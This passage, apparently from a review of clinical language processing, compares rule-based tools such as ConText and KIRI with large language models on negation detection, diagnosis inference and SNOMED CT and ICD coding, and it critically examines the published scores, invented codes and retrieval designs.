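4. End the scope early at a termination term. "But" ends a negation, and "presenting" ends a history.
5. Change the value for every condition inside the scope, then move to the next trigger.

In "62M c/o SOB, denies CP", the shortness of breath comes before "denies" and keeps its default values, while the chest pain falls within the scope of "denies" and is negated. In "Father had MI", the trigger "father" assigns the infarction to someone other than the patient. ConText should therefore classify all three conditions correctly.

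ConText wrongly negates the asthma in "has not been on steroids for his asthma" because it extends the scope of "not" to the end of the sentence. The patient has asthma but has not been taking steroids for it. The original NegEx rule would make the same mistake, because exactly five words separate "not" from "asthma".

The table shows how ConText did on the 90 emergency reports.

| What ConText had to recognise | Cases | Recall | Precision |
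|---|---|---|---|
| Negated condition | 773 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hypothetical condition ("return if she develops fever") | 40 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Historical condition (began at least 14 days earlier) | 95 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Someone else's condition | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These scores may be slightly high, because the one physician who created the reference standard revised it after seeing the software's output. Performance was weakest on timing. "History" can refer to years of lung disease or a few days of a blocked nose. ConText also missed a cough that had lasted "the last couple of weeks" because its pattern required a digit.

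Eight cases are too few to judge how well ConText handles relatives' conditions, and two of its four misses happened only because "family history" wasn't on the trigger list. *SIFR annotator* summarises a larger test of a French version, which had an F1 of 0.79 to 0.91 for conditions belonging to someone other than the patient and 0.84 to 0.86 for negation.

### GPT-4o against a rule from 2001

As late as 2024, *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* described ConText as widely adopted and found no clear evidence that statistical methods beat it. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) provide such evidence in *Beyond Negation Detection*. They used the 2010 i2b2 dataset, a standard set of hospital notes in which annotators labelled the status of each medical problem. The scores below appear to be F1.

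| Status | Example | Mentions | NegEx | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 8,622 | not covered | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | "likely embolic" | 652 | not covered | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | a painkiller "p.r.n. pain" | 445 | not covered | 0.677 | 0.911 |
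| Someone else's | "Mother suffer MI" | 131 | not covered | 0.805 | 0.943 |

GPT-4o scored slightly below NegEx on plain negation. Its advantage is that one prompt also covers the other categories, though it was weak on some of them. For example, it often misjudged the hypothetical category, which includes prescriptions to take a painkiller "p.r.n. pain" (as needed for pain), since these don't show that the patient is in pain now.

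The gap between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model is probably somewhat exaggerated. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells software for this task. The dataset's terms also barred them from sending the notes to an outside service, so they replaced personal details and medical terms before GPT-4o received the text, which may have made some sentences harder to interpret. Still, *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a German study of emergency medicine, also found that a fine-tuned model did better. The two zero-shot models it tested, both smaller than GPT-4o, were unreliable on negation.

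More context didn't help the fine-tuned Llama model either. It did worse with the whole document than with two sentences on each side of the mention.

### GPT-4 on intensive care notes

A hospital could also let a classic tool find the concepts and ask a language model about their context. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this on American intensive care notes in *Evaluation of General Large Language Models in Contextually Assessing Semantic Concepts*. They used 10 of their 160 sampled notes to develop the annotation rules and took their results from the other 150, in which MetaMap found 2,288 mentions of diseases, symptoms and mental disorders.

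Nine clinicians labelled the concepts, with one nurse and one physician assigned to each. They judged whether MetaMap had chosen the right concept, whether the condition was being dealt with in the current encounter, and whether it needed to be negated. To judge negation, Liu and colleagues asked whether the condition had already been treated rather than whether the patient denied it. The results therefore provide little information about phrases like "denies CP".

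They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model) the same questions, without giving worked examples. The table shows GPT-4's F1 for each prompt, separately for the 1,441 concepts on which the two clinicians always agreed and the 798 on which they disagreed at least once.

| Question | Prompt | Clinicians agreed | Clinicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right concept? | One question | 0.966 | 0.926 |
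| Current encounter? | 1: one short question | 0.938 | 0.671 |
| Current encounter? | 2: several sub-questions | 0.888 | 0.635 |
| Current encounter? | 3: sub-questions that also cover suspected diagnoses and flare-ups of chronic disease | 0.948 | 0.707 |
| Negated? | 1: one short question | 0.944 | 0.804 |
| Negated? | 2: one question that names two situations that count | 0.941 | 0.636 |
| Negated? | 3: several sub-questions, with room for uncertainty | 0.908 | 0.805 |

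For concepts on which the clinicians agreed, prompt wording had little effect on GPT-4's performance. GPT-3.5 was far more sensitive to wording, and its negation score on the same concepts ranged from 0.192 to 0.805 across prompts.

But the high scores are less impressive because most of the concepts had the same correct answer. On the first timing prompt, the small open model Llama 2 7B answered yes every time and scored 0.864 across all the concepts, slightly higher than GPT-4's 0.861.

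The negation scores have the same problem. They seem to be averages over negated and non-negated concepts, weighted by how common each is. With the second prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.963 on the agreed concepts, above GPT-4's best of 0.944. But its accuracy, precision and F1 are exactly what a model would get by always giving the same answer, if that answer were right 97.5% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore no evidence that it can recognise a condition that needs negating. The disputed concepts are more informative, because the same pattern of constant answers scored 0.704 there, while GPT-4 reached about 0.80 with two of its three prompts.

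The clinicians also rated a sample of GPT-4's written explanations. They rated them completely factual 92% of the time for negation, but only 70% for timing. In one case, a patient had arrived by transfer with nausea, and GPT-4 concluded that the nausea was no longer current because the note mentioned it only once. Another note said "Altered mental status (not Delirium)". GPT-4 was asked whether the word "Delirium" represented the concept delirium, and it said no because it treated a question about meaning as one about negation. A system that accepted this answer would discard a correctly identified concept.

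### Diagnoses that nobody wrote down

NegEx and ConText need a mention to work on, and the invented note contains none for obesity or macrocytosis.

A programmer can write a rule that uses a number to determine whether a patient has a condition. The system that ConText was built for marked tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) as absent when a report gave a pulse of 75. A similar rule could mark obesity as present when a report gives a BMI of 37. But each diagnosis needs its own rule, and many clues to a diagnosis aren't numbers.

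*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) describes a discharge summary that lists calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide. Doctors give calcium acetate to dialysis patients to control phosphate, valganciclovir to kidney transplant patients to prevent a viral infection, and furosemide to remove excess fluid. The annotators concluded that the patient had kidney failure, but GPT-5 rejected the diagnosis because the note didn't state it. The annotators' inference is reasonable but not certain, since furosemide is also commonly used to treat heart failure.

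The evidence for a code is sometimes scattered across a summary. In another of the paper's cases, the summary recorded a bone biopsy of a vertebra in one place and, 1,446 tokens away, the procedure that showed how the surgeon had reached the vertebra. GPT-5 missed the correct procedure code, which depended on both.

### MedicalBench

Yang and colleagues built MedicalBench to test this kind of inference. A model receives a discharge summary and one candidate diagnosis or procedure, and classifies whether the summary supports the candidate. It doesn't have to search for concepts or produce a code. The benchmark has 823 such pairs, 352 positive and 471 negative. Two medically trained annotators judged each pair, and reviewers resolved disagreements or dropped the pair. The public version, *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026), has only 405 pairs, so scores from the two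 versions aren't directly comparable.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 |

All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may well score higher. F1 is a poor measure here because a useless program that answered yes to all 823 pairs would score 0.60 (precision 0.43, recall 1), higher than any model in the table. Accuracy is a fairer measure. In the run for which full counts exist, GPT-5 was right on 66% of the pairs, compared with 43% for always answering yes and 57% for always answering no.

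The fine-tuned baseline, PLM-ICD, is tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, was 0.55, compared with about 0.43 for random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all did better than PLM-ICD without any training on the task.

None of these figures estimates how often a model would be right on ordinary notes, because of how Yang and colleagues chose the pairs. They started with the codes that professional coders had assigned to each hospital stay and asked GPT-4o-mini and o3 whether the discharge summary supported each one. Annotators then checked only the codes that both models had rejected. This removed the easy cases, which may be most of them. Many of the negatives are also deliberately confusing, such as a concept whose name closely resembles that of a correct one.

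The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Google's, if models from the same company tend to miss the same things. It makes o3's own score puzzling too, because o3 was supposed to have rejected all the positives. An F1 of 0.48 requires a recall of at least 0.31, so o3 must have accepted about a third or more of them. Its answers may vary from run to run, or some positives may have entered the benchmark another way.

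Billing coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis, so a doctor had presumably stated many of these conditions somewhere in the record other than the discharge summary. A hospital with access to the whole record may do better to search the other notes than to use a model that infers more.

MedicalBench also contains errors of context. In one summary, doctors couldn't exclude a myocardial infarction but thought it less likely than another heart condition. GPT-5 accepted this as support for "old myocardial infarction" because the words matched. The doctors were discussing a possible new infarction, and nothing in the note pointed to an earlier one. ConText was built to catch this sort of mistake.

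### Asking for implied evidence

The wording of the prompt greatly affected GPT-5's results. The standard prompt defined three kinds of answer (explicit, implicit and unrelated) and gave low haemoglobin as an example of implicit evidence for anaemia. Yang and colleagues compared this prompt with a shorter one that didn't mention implied evidence and a version that added "reasoning cues", such as a sentence explaining that the note describes low haemoglobin, which indicates anaemia.

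| Prompt | Correct yes (of 352) | Wrong yes (of 471) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for implied evidence | 85 | 86 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Standard | 175 | 102 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Standard with reasoning cues | 241 | 77 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

GPT-5 gave 90 more correct diagnoses and 16 more wrong ones when the prompt asked for implied evidence. Yang and colleagues write that it gave more wrong diagnoses without the request, but their counts show fewer. Precision fell without the request only because correct diagnoses dropped by a larger proportion than wrong ones. The shorter prompt also left out the definitions and examples and changed the answer format, so the request may not account for the whole difference.

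The trade of 90 for 16 looks excellent partly because 43% of the candidate pairs in MedicalBench are correct. A hospital that checked each note against hundreds of possible diagnoses would have far more wrong candidates than right ones, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate could outweigh the gain.

The jump to 0.72 is harder to interpret because it isn't clear who supplied the cues. Yang and colleagues say they paraphrased "the retrieved evidence", a phrase that follows a discussion of how well models retrieve evidence, which suggests that GPT-5 had found the evidence. But the annotators had also written a short explanation for each supported diagnosis, and the example cue reads much like one of those. If the cues came from the annotators and existed only for the positives, they would have revealed the answer. GPT-5 still missed 111 positives, which is some evidence against this but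 doesn't rule it out.

If GPT-5 found the evidence itself, a hospital could get a similar gain by running the model twice, first to collect evidence and then to assess it, but if the annotators supplied the evidence, the hospital would need experts to read each note first.

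## Wrong and invented codes

Once a system has found "MI" in the invented note and attributed the infarction to the father, it still has to supply an identifier. A classic tool copies one from a stored list, so it can choose the wrong identifier but can't invent one. A language model working from memory generates the identifier a few digits at a time, the same way it generates words. Each group of digits only has to be likely given what came before, and nothing checks the finished number against the terminology, so the number may not belong to any concept.

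Invented codes are alarming but fairly easy to remove, because software can look up every code and reject those that don't exist. This check doesn't catch real codes that mean the wrong thing. When generating codes from memory, GPT-4 and three newer models each returned more than twice as many real but incorrect codes as invented ones.

### GPT-4 and billing codes

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested how well models recall billing codes with no clinical notes to read. They collected the distinct codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used over a year, gave each model a code's official description and asked for the code. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, the American system for billing procedures. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did best.

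| Coding system | Codes tested | Exactly right | Real but not the right code | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 7,697 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| CPT | 3,673 | 50% | 47% | 3% |

These are shares of all answers. The paper reports invented codes as a share of wrong answers, so its ICD-10-CM figure is 18.5%.

Some of GPT-4's misses were harmless. Two physicians graded a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes, and GPT-4 missed 46 of them. Five of its answers for those 46 meant the same as the right code, and six were correct but too general.

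GPT-4 also did much better on that sample (75.5% exactly right) than on the full list, because Soroush and colleagues had weighted the sample towards codes the hospitals used often. They think common codes also appear more often in the text that models learn from. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) supports this with evidence from other terminologies. The identifiers a model recalled correctly tended to appear more often in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, than those it got wrong.

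GPT-4's errors in ICD codes were most likely to begin after the three-character category, so a wrong code could still indicate roughly the right disease. Newer models seem to have less trouble with the later characters. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on patient records and found that their ICD-10 codes were rarely too general and that most errors came from choosing the wrong diagnosis.

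### One SNOMED CT identifier, digit by digit

A SNOMED CT code can't be partly right in this way, because its digits have no medical meaning. They do have a structure, which SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* describes. The code for myocardial infarction, 22298006, has three parts.

| Digits | Part | What it tells software |
|---|---|---|
| 22298 | Item identifier | Which item this is |
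| 00 | Partition identifier | That this is a concept from the International Edition |
| 6 | Check digit | Whether someone has mistyped the rest |

SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier* lists the other permitted values, such as 01 for a description and 10 for a concept from an extension, which is a set of concepts that a country or organisation adds for its own use. Extension codes are longer because they include seven digits before the partition to identify the organisation. In 11000001102, an example from SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers*, the item is 1, the organisation is 1000001, the partition is 10 and the check digit is 2.

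SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes how to verify the check digit. Starting from the right, software replaces each digit using a table that depends on the digit's position, then combines the replacement with a running value using a second table. The running value starts at 0, and the code is well formed only if it also ends at 0. The steps for 22298006 are as follows.

| Digit, from the right | Replacement | Running value |
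|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second table doesn't follow ordinary addition, so 6 and 1 give 5 in the second row. The digit 2 occurs three times in the code and has a different replacement each time. As a result, neighbouring items have unrelated check digits. The check digit is 1 for 22297, 6 for 22298 and 3 for 22299. A model can get the last digit right by recalling the whole code or by doing the calculation, but a general sense of what SNOMED CT codes look like won't help.

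A model might split 22298006 into the tokens "222", "980" and "06", which don't line up with the code's three parts. Soroush and colleagues suspect that such splits hide the structure of medical codes from language models.

The check catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. A number with a random last digit has a one in ten chance of passing. A number that passes is well formed, but SNOMED International may never have assigned it to anything.

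### Three newer models on SNOMED CT

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the SNOMED CT codes in real discharge summaries. They split 272 summaries from a Boston hospital into 204 for training the systems that need it and 68 for testing, which contain 24,087 coded mentions. They tested each model in four settings.

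| Setting | What the model received | What it had to return |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions supplied | The note and a list of its mentions | A code for each mention |
| End to end | The note | Each mention, its character positions and its code |
| Mention text | The note | Each mention, which occurrence of the text it was, and its code |
| Retrieval | The note, then five candidate codes for each mention it had found | Each mention, then a choice from the candidates |

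Born and colleagues counted a code as invented if it wasn't in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT, which combines the International Edition with an American extension. They reported invented codes both as a share of all the codes a model returned and as a share of the distinct codes.

The percentage of invented codes can differ greatly depending on whether repeated codes are counted. If a model returns the real code for high blood pressure eight times and two different invented codes once each, 20% of all the codes it returns are invented, compared with about 67% (two of three) of the distinct codes.

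| Setting | GPT-5.2: all | GPT-5.2: distinct | Opus 4.6: all | Opus 4.6: distinct | Sonnet 4.5: all | Sonnet 4.5: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions supplied | 14.3% | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 55.0% |
| Mention text | 13.6% | 28.3% | 10.9% | 24.9% | 17.8% | 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% | 0% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.02% |

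Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of all codes were invented. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 20% to nearly 55%, which is the share of distinct codes. The lower range is a better estimate of how many entries in a hospital's records would be meaningless. The higher range arises because the models repeated invented codes less often than real ones. In Sonnet's end-to-end run, the average real code appeared about five times as often as the average invented one.

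Supplying the mentions usually made invention worse, as the abstract also reports, but Opus and Sonnet both invented a smaller share of their distinct codes with the mentions supplied than they did end to end. The prompts may partly explain the increases in the other cases. The prompt for supplied mentions required a code for every mention, while the end-to-end prompt instructed the model to answer with a row of zeros if it was unsure. A model that chooses its own mentions can also skip the ones it has no code for.

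### What the invented codes looked like

Nearly all of the invented codes were malformed, usually because the check digit was wrong. In the paper's results, the malformed share was 96% or more in every setting without retrieval, although its conclusion gives the share as about a third. A hospital could therefore catch most invented codes with a short script and no copy of the terminology.

At most one invented code in 25 passed the check, whereas about one in ten would have passed if the models had chosen last digits at random. One possible reason for the lower rate is that many invented codes were real codes with a single digit wrong, an error the check always catches. Another is that some well-formed inventions matched numbers that SNOMED International had already assigned, so they would have counted as real codes with the wrong meaning.

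Laboratory abbreviations led to invented codes most often. MCV, from the invented note, was among the worst, along with the red-cell measurements MCH, MCHC and RDW. For these, the two Claude models tended to produce numbers that resembled SNOMED CT codes, or codes that were real but out of date. GPT-5.2 more often gave codes from LOINC, a terminology for laboratory tests and other measurements, despite the instruction to use SNOMED CT. One of its codes for MCV, 787-2, is correct in LOINC, but another, 33728-7, is the code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

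This is surprising, because almost every discharge summary lists blood results, and Soroush and colleagues found that models did better on common codes. Born and colleagues tested for the same effect and found almost none, with a correlation of −0.04 between how often a concept appeared in 100,000 summaries and how often the models invented a code for it. The two teams probably measured different things. Doctors often write "MCV" but don't write its SNOMED CT code beside it, so the abbreviation can appear thousands of times in a model's training data without the code. Billing codes, by contrast, appear next to their descriptions in many public lists.

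A lack of suitable codes doesn't explain the invented codes either. When the models returned mention texts, 66 to 75 of the 100 mentions with the most invented codes had a code somewhere in the reference standard.

When SNOMED International retires a concept, it keeps the code on file as inactive, so checking only whether a code exists will not catch it. Retired codes made up 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes produced without retrieval, apparently in addition to the invented codes. Models learn from text written over many years, which seldom names the SNOMED release it used. Commercial software can also return retired codes if its list is old. Of the distinct codes from Amazon's Comprehend Medical, 3.5% were retired.

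The models also mixed codes from different extensions. Even the setting that mixed the fewest, Opus with the mentions supplied, included codes from Britain's National Health Service and from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes are real, but another hospital's software may not recognise them. They can't have been common, since at most 1.3% of the distinct codes in any setting were well formed but missing from the US edition.

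| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | 22298007 for myocardial infarction | The check digit |
| Well-formed code that nobody has assigned | A made-up number with a lucky last digit | A search of the terminology |
| Retired code | A concept withdrawn in an earlier release | A search that also checks whether the code is active |
| Code from another edition | A British code in an American record | A search of the edition that the hospital uses |
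| Code from another terminology | 787-2 for MCV | A check of the format |
| Real code for the wrong concept | Cerebral palsy for "CP" in the invented note | Someone, or something, that reads the note |

### Real codes with the wrong meaning

The last error is easiest to see in the setting where mentions were supplied, because the models only had to choose codes. The results below are per 100 mentions.

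| Model | Right code | Real but wrong code | Invented code | Right, if invented codes are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 56 | 14 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 41 | 14 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 42 | 19 | 48% |

If a filter deleted every invented code, Opus would still be wrong on nearly half of the remaining codes, and GPT-5.2 on about two-thirds. Those errors would be harder to notice because every code left would look legitimate.

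Born and colleagues' reference standard probably makes these figures look worse than they are. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells software for this task, and they used a commercial engine to relabel the summaries. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to remove the 13% of labels that seemed wrong. The remaining labels took priority over those of the clinicians who first annotated the notes. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their product and treat its score only as an upper limit.

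The relabelling also affects the other systems' scores. In one set of blood results, the clinicians had coded "Creat" as a creatinine measurement, but the new label is a serum creatinine measurement, so a model that agreed with the clinicians would now be marked wrong. When the models chose a real but wrong concept, it was about as likely to be too specific as too general, which is consistent with a disagreement over how much detail to code. Some of these answers would presumably satisfy a human coder, though nobody has counted how many.

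The invention rates don't have this weakness, because a code is either in the SNOMED CT release or not, regardless of who labelled the notes. A cleaner test of accuracy is also possible now, using the public benchmark described in *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 newly annotated notes that competitors can't see. Hardman, Banks and colleagues have also corrected about 4.5% of the clinicians' original annotations since the version that Born and colleagues cite.

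A study from Leipzig suggests that models also give valid but wrong codes in coding systems other than SNOMED CT. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, gave GPT-5 the surgeons' reports on 100 brain tumour operations and asked for the German procedure codes. They counted both non-existent codes and real codes attached to the wrong procedure as hallucinations.

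| What GPT-5 received with each report | Reports coded entirely correctly | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 44 | 105 |
| The official catalogue of codes | 44 | 51 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Coding rules for this operation | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The 662-page catalogue halved the hallucinations but didn't increase the number of correct reports. It lists the codes that exist but gives little help in deciding which ones a particular operation needs. The rules and examples did help with that choice, but Lehmann and colleagues wrote them for a single type of surgery, and a hospital would need a set for every type it performs.

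### Retrieval and the scores

Invented codes almost disappeared in Born and colleagues' retrieval setting. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the Claude models produced one each among roughly 30,000 answers, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". *Large language models as medical code selectors* reported a similar result for a primary care classification. Most of the 33 models it tested invented almost no codes when the prompt included search results, but they tended to choose a code even when they should have declined.

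Whether retrieval also made the codes more accurate depends on which column of the results one reads. Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval sharply lowered recall. For Opus, the published recall is 55% in the mention-text setting and 25% with retrieval. But the 55% is very unlikely to be a share of correct codes, because Opus gave the right code for only 45% of mentions when it was given all of them, and in the mention-text setting it also had to find them. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with 45% and 30%. Recall in the mention-text setting probably counts a mention as found whatever code the model gave it, while recall with retrieval seems to require the right code. If so, the apparent fall compares two different measures, and the precision columns have the same problem.

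The results can be compared using intersection over union (IoU), which Born and colleagues calculated the same way throughout. For each code, IoU is the number of characters to which both the system and the reference standard assigned that code, divided by the number to which at least one of them did. If the right answer is "CT head", a system that marks only "CT" with the correct code scores 2/7, or 0.29, and one that marks "CT head" with a different code scores 0. The final score is the average over all distinct codes.

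| Setting or system | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Mention text | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Mentions supplied | 0.067 | 0.124 | 0.080 |
| Retrieval | 0.117 | 0.146 | 0.141 |

Retrieval was the best setting for all three models by this measure, even though they had to find the mentions themselves. The end-to-end scores are close to zero largely because language models are bad at counting characters.

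Average IoU exaggerates the models' weakness because it includes codes that only the system used. Each of those scores 0, so a model that returns hundreds of different invented codes adds hundreds of zeros. This helps to explain how Opus could get 45% of the codes right and still score 0.124. It also means that part of the gain from retrieval comes from removing these zeros rather than from choosing better codes.

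Born and colleagues tried only one simple form of retrieval. They compared each mention with the official full names of SNOMED CT concepts and kept the five closest in meaning. They didn't include synonyms, try longer lists or add a second round of ranking. If the right concept wasn't among the five, the model couldn't choose it. These scores come from a basic search, so they don't show how well retrieval could work with other designs, such as the two-stage system of Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea.

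### A dictionary that beat the models

KIRI, a dictionary system, invented no codes and scored 0.505 on the same 68 summaries, more than three times the best language model's score. A team at the KI Research Institute in Israel built it for the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge, which SNOMED International sponsored between December 2023 and March 2024. Gibboni reports in *Meet the winners of the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* that the team had planned to use a language model and wrote the dictionary only as a baseline, but switched to improving the dictionary when it looked more promising fairly early on.

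Each entry in KIRI's dictionary combines a mention with the heading of the section where it appears, so the same word can have different codes under different headings. The entries come from the annotated training notes and from SNOMED CT's names, with extra synonyms. Simple rules then add variants, such as the same words in a different order. To code a new note, KIRI splits it into sections and looks for matches. Where matches overlap, it chooses the longer one, and it chooses an entry for that section over a general one.

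KIRI had an advantage in the comparison with language models because it learned from 204 summaries that Born and colleagues had labelled in the same way as the test notes. It could learn conventions such as coding "Creat" as a serum measurement, while the language models had no examples. The competition is better evidence, since clinicians made the labels and every team could train on them. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) gives these IoU scores.

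| System | Method | All codes | Codes in the training notes | Codes not in the training notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary | 0.420 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
| SNOBERT | Two fine-tuned models of the BERT type | 0.419 | 0.521 | 0.235 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Fine-tuned language models with retrieval | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.231 |

KIRI's lead over SNOBERT was too small to be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that dictionaries are better than trained models. All three systems depended heavily on examples, and KIRI's score roughly halved on codes it hadn't seen in training. Even that lower score, 0.270, is well above what any prompted model scored with retrieval in Born and colleagues' test, although the labels in the two tests differ.

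KIRI makes the kind of errors one would expect from a lookup. The annotators coded "stable" and a few similar phrases as "patient's condition stable" 206 times and as "symptom not changed" 20 times. KIRI and the other two winning systems missed all 20 cases of "symptom not changed". Davidson and colleagues suspect that models fall back on the most common code for a phrase when they have seen too few examples to learn what the context implies. They also admit that annotators may have chosen different codes for the same meaning, in which case the context would not show which code to use.

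## Models that search the terminology before choosing a code

GPT-5.2 and two Claude models gave the wrong SNOMED CT code for more than half of the mentions they received when working from memory. Software can instead search the terminology first and show the model a few real concepts. Choosing among these is much easier than producing an eight-digit number. *Large language models as medical code selectors* divides the job into extracting a term, retrieving candidate codes, and selecting one of them or none.

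Designs differ mainly in how they retrieve candidate codes. The candidates can come from a classic tool, from a search by meaning, or from the model searching the terminology itself over several turns. The last approach did best in a test on 11 datasets, although its average F1 was only 0.51.

### Adding a model to a classic tool

*Generalizable and Scalable Multistage Biomedical Concept Normalization Leveraging Large Language Models* (Dobbins, 2024) added a language model to three existing methods: MetaMapLite, QuickUMLS and BM25. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks search results by the words they share with the query. The language models were GPT-3.5-turbo and Vicuna 13B, an open model based on Llama. The test used 5,523 mentions of diseases and conditions from MedMentions, the collection of research abstracts. The systems were given the mentions and only had to find the right UMLS concept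 for each.

The model first suggested up to three alternative phrasings of each mention. For "SOB", these might be "shortness of breath", "dyspnoea" and "breathlessness". The tool looked up the original mention and each suggestion. The model then read each candidate concept alongside the surrounding text and judged whether the concept and the mention meant the same thing. In the version below, the system also kept the first candidate even if the model rejected it. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

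| Tool | Alone | With GPT-3.5's synonyms | GPT-3.5, both steps | Vicuna, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMapLite | 0.32, 0.67, 0.43 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.19 | 0.38, 0.78, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.75, 0.56 |
| QuickUMLS | 0.22, 0.49, 0.30 | 0.08, 0.66, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.66, 0.41 | 0.36, 0.62, 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.18, 0.78, 0.28 | 0.13, 0.85, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.84, 0.38 | 0.33, 0.79, 0.47 |

The synonyms raised recall but brought in so many wrong concepts that F1 fell. Removing the wrong ones then raised F1 above its original level, by 0.07 to 0.11 with GPT-3.5 and by 0.12 to 0.19 with Vicuna. GPT-3.5 kept more of the right concepts, but Vicuna had the higher F1 because its final lists contained fewer wrong ones.

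Some of the gain in precision probably came from shortening the lists. If each mention has one right answer, the figures imply that MetaMapLite alone returned about two concepts per mention and BM25 more than four. A rule that kept only each tool's first candidate might also have raised precision, but Dobbins reports no results for one. Even the best version of MetaMapLite returned about 1.7 concepts per mention, so a hospital that needs a single code would have to add a step to choose one.

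Dobbins also compared asking Vicuna about one candidate at a time with showing it the whole list and asking for at most two. With BM25, recall on a sample of 1,000 mentions was 0.73 to 0.76 when Vicuna judged candidates separately and 0.52 to 0.55 when it chose from a list. F1 differed much less, and judging candidates separately takes one call to the model per candidate.

### Search by meaning

A classic tool can miss a concept whose name looks nothing like the mention. Embedding search avoids this problem by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The software computes an embedding for every concept in the terminology once, then compares each mention's embedding with all of them and returns the closest concept.

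*Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools* (Kwan, 2024) responds to Soroush and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4 recalled only 34% of ICD-10-CM codes. Kwan used a search model, ColBERT-V2, to retrieve 15 codes for each condition, and GPT-3.5-turbo then picked one. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the right code for all 100 test conditions, compared with six without the search.

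The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because each query was essentially the description of its own answer. Kwan, Chen and Cheung (2026), in the journal version, *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding*, explain that they drew the 100 conditions at random from the official ICD-10-CM list. The search index also came from the official codes, so an ordinary search for identical text should have done about as well. The random draw also helps explain the score of six, because many codes on the list are ones that doctors rarely need, such as "Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela". The test shows that a lookup makes up for a model's poor memory for codes, but not how well it works on doctors' notes, which don't use the ICD's wording.

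In *REAL*, Shlyk, Groza and colleagues (2024) tried a similar design on real text. They linked mentions to the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a terminology of abnormalities seen in human disease. GPT-3.5 first listed the mentions in a text and wrote a short definition of each. The search then compared each mention and its definition with the names and definitions of 18,536 HPO concepts and returned the three closest. For "skin tumors", these were "Neoplasm of the skin", "Abnormality of the skin" and "Cutaneous melanoma". GPT-3.5 chose one or none and rated its confidence, and the system kept only the answers rated high.

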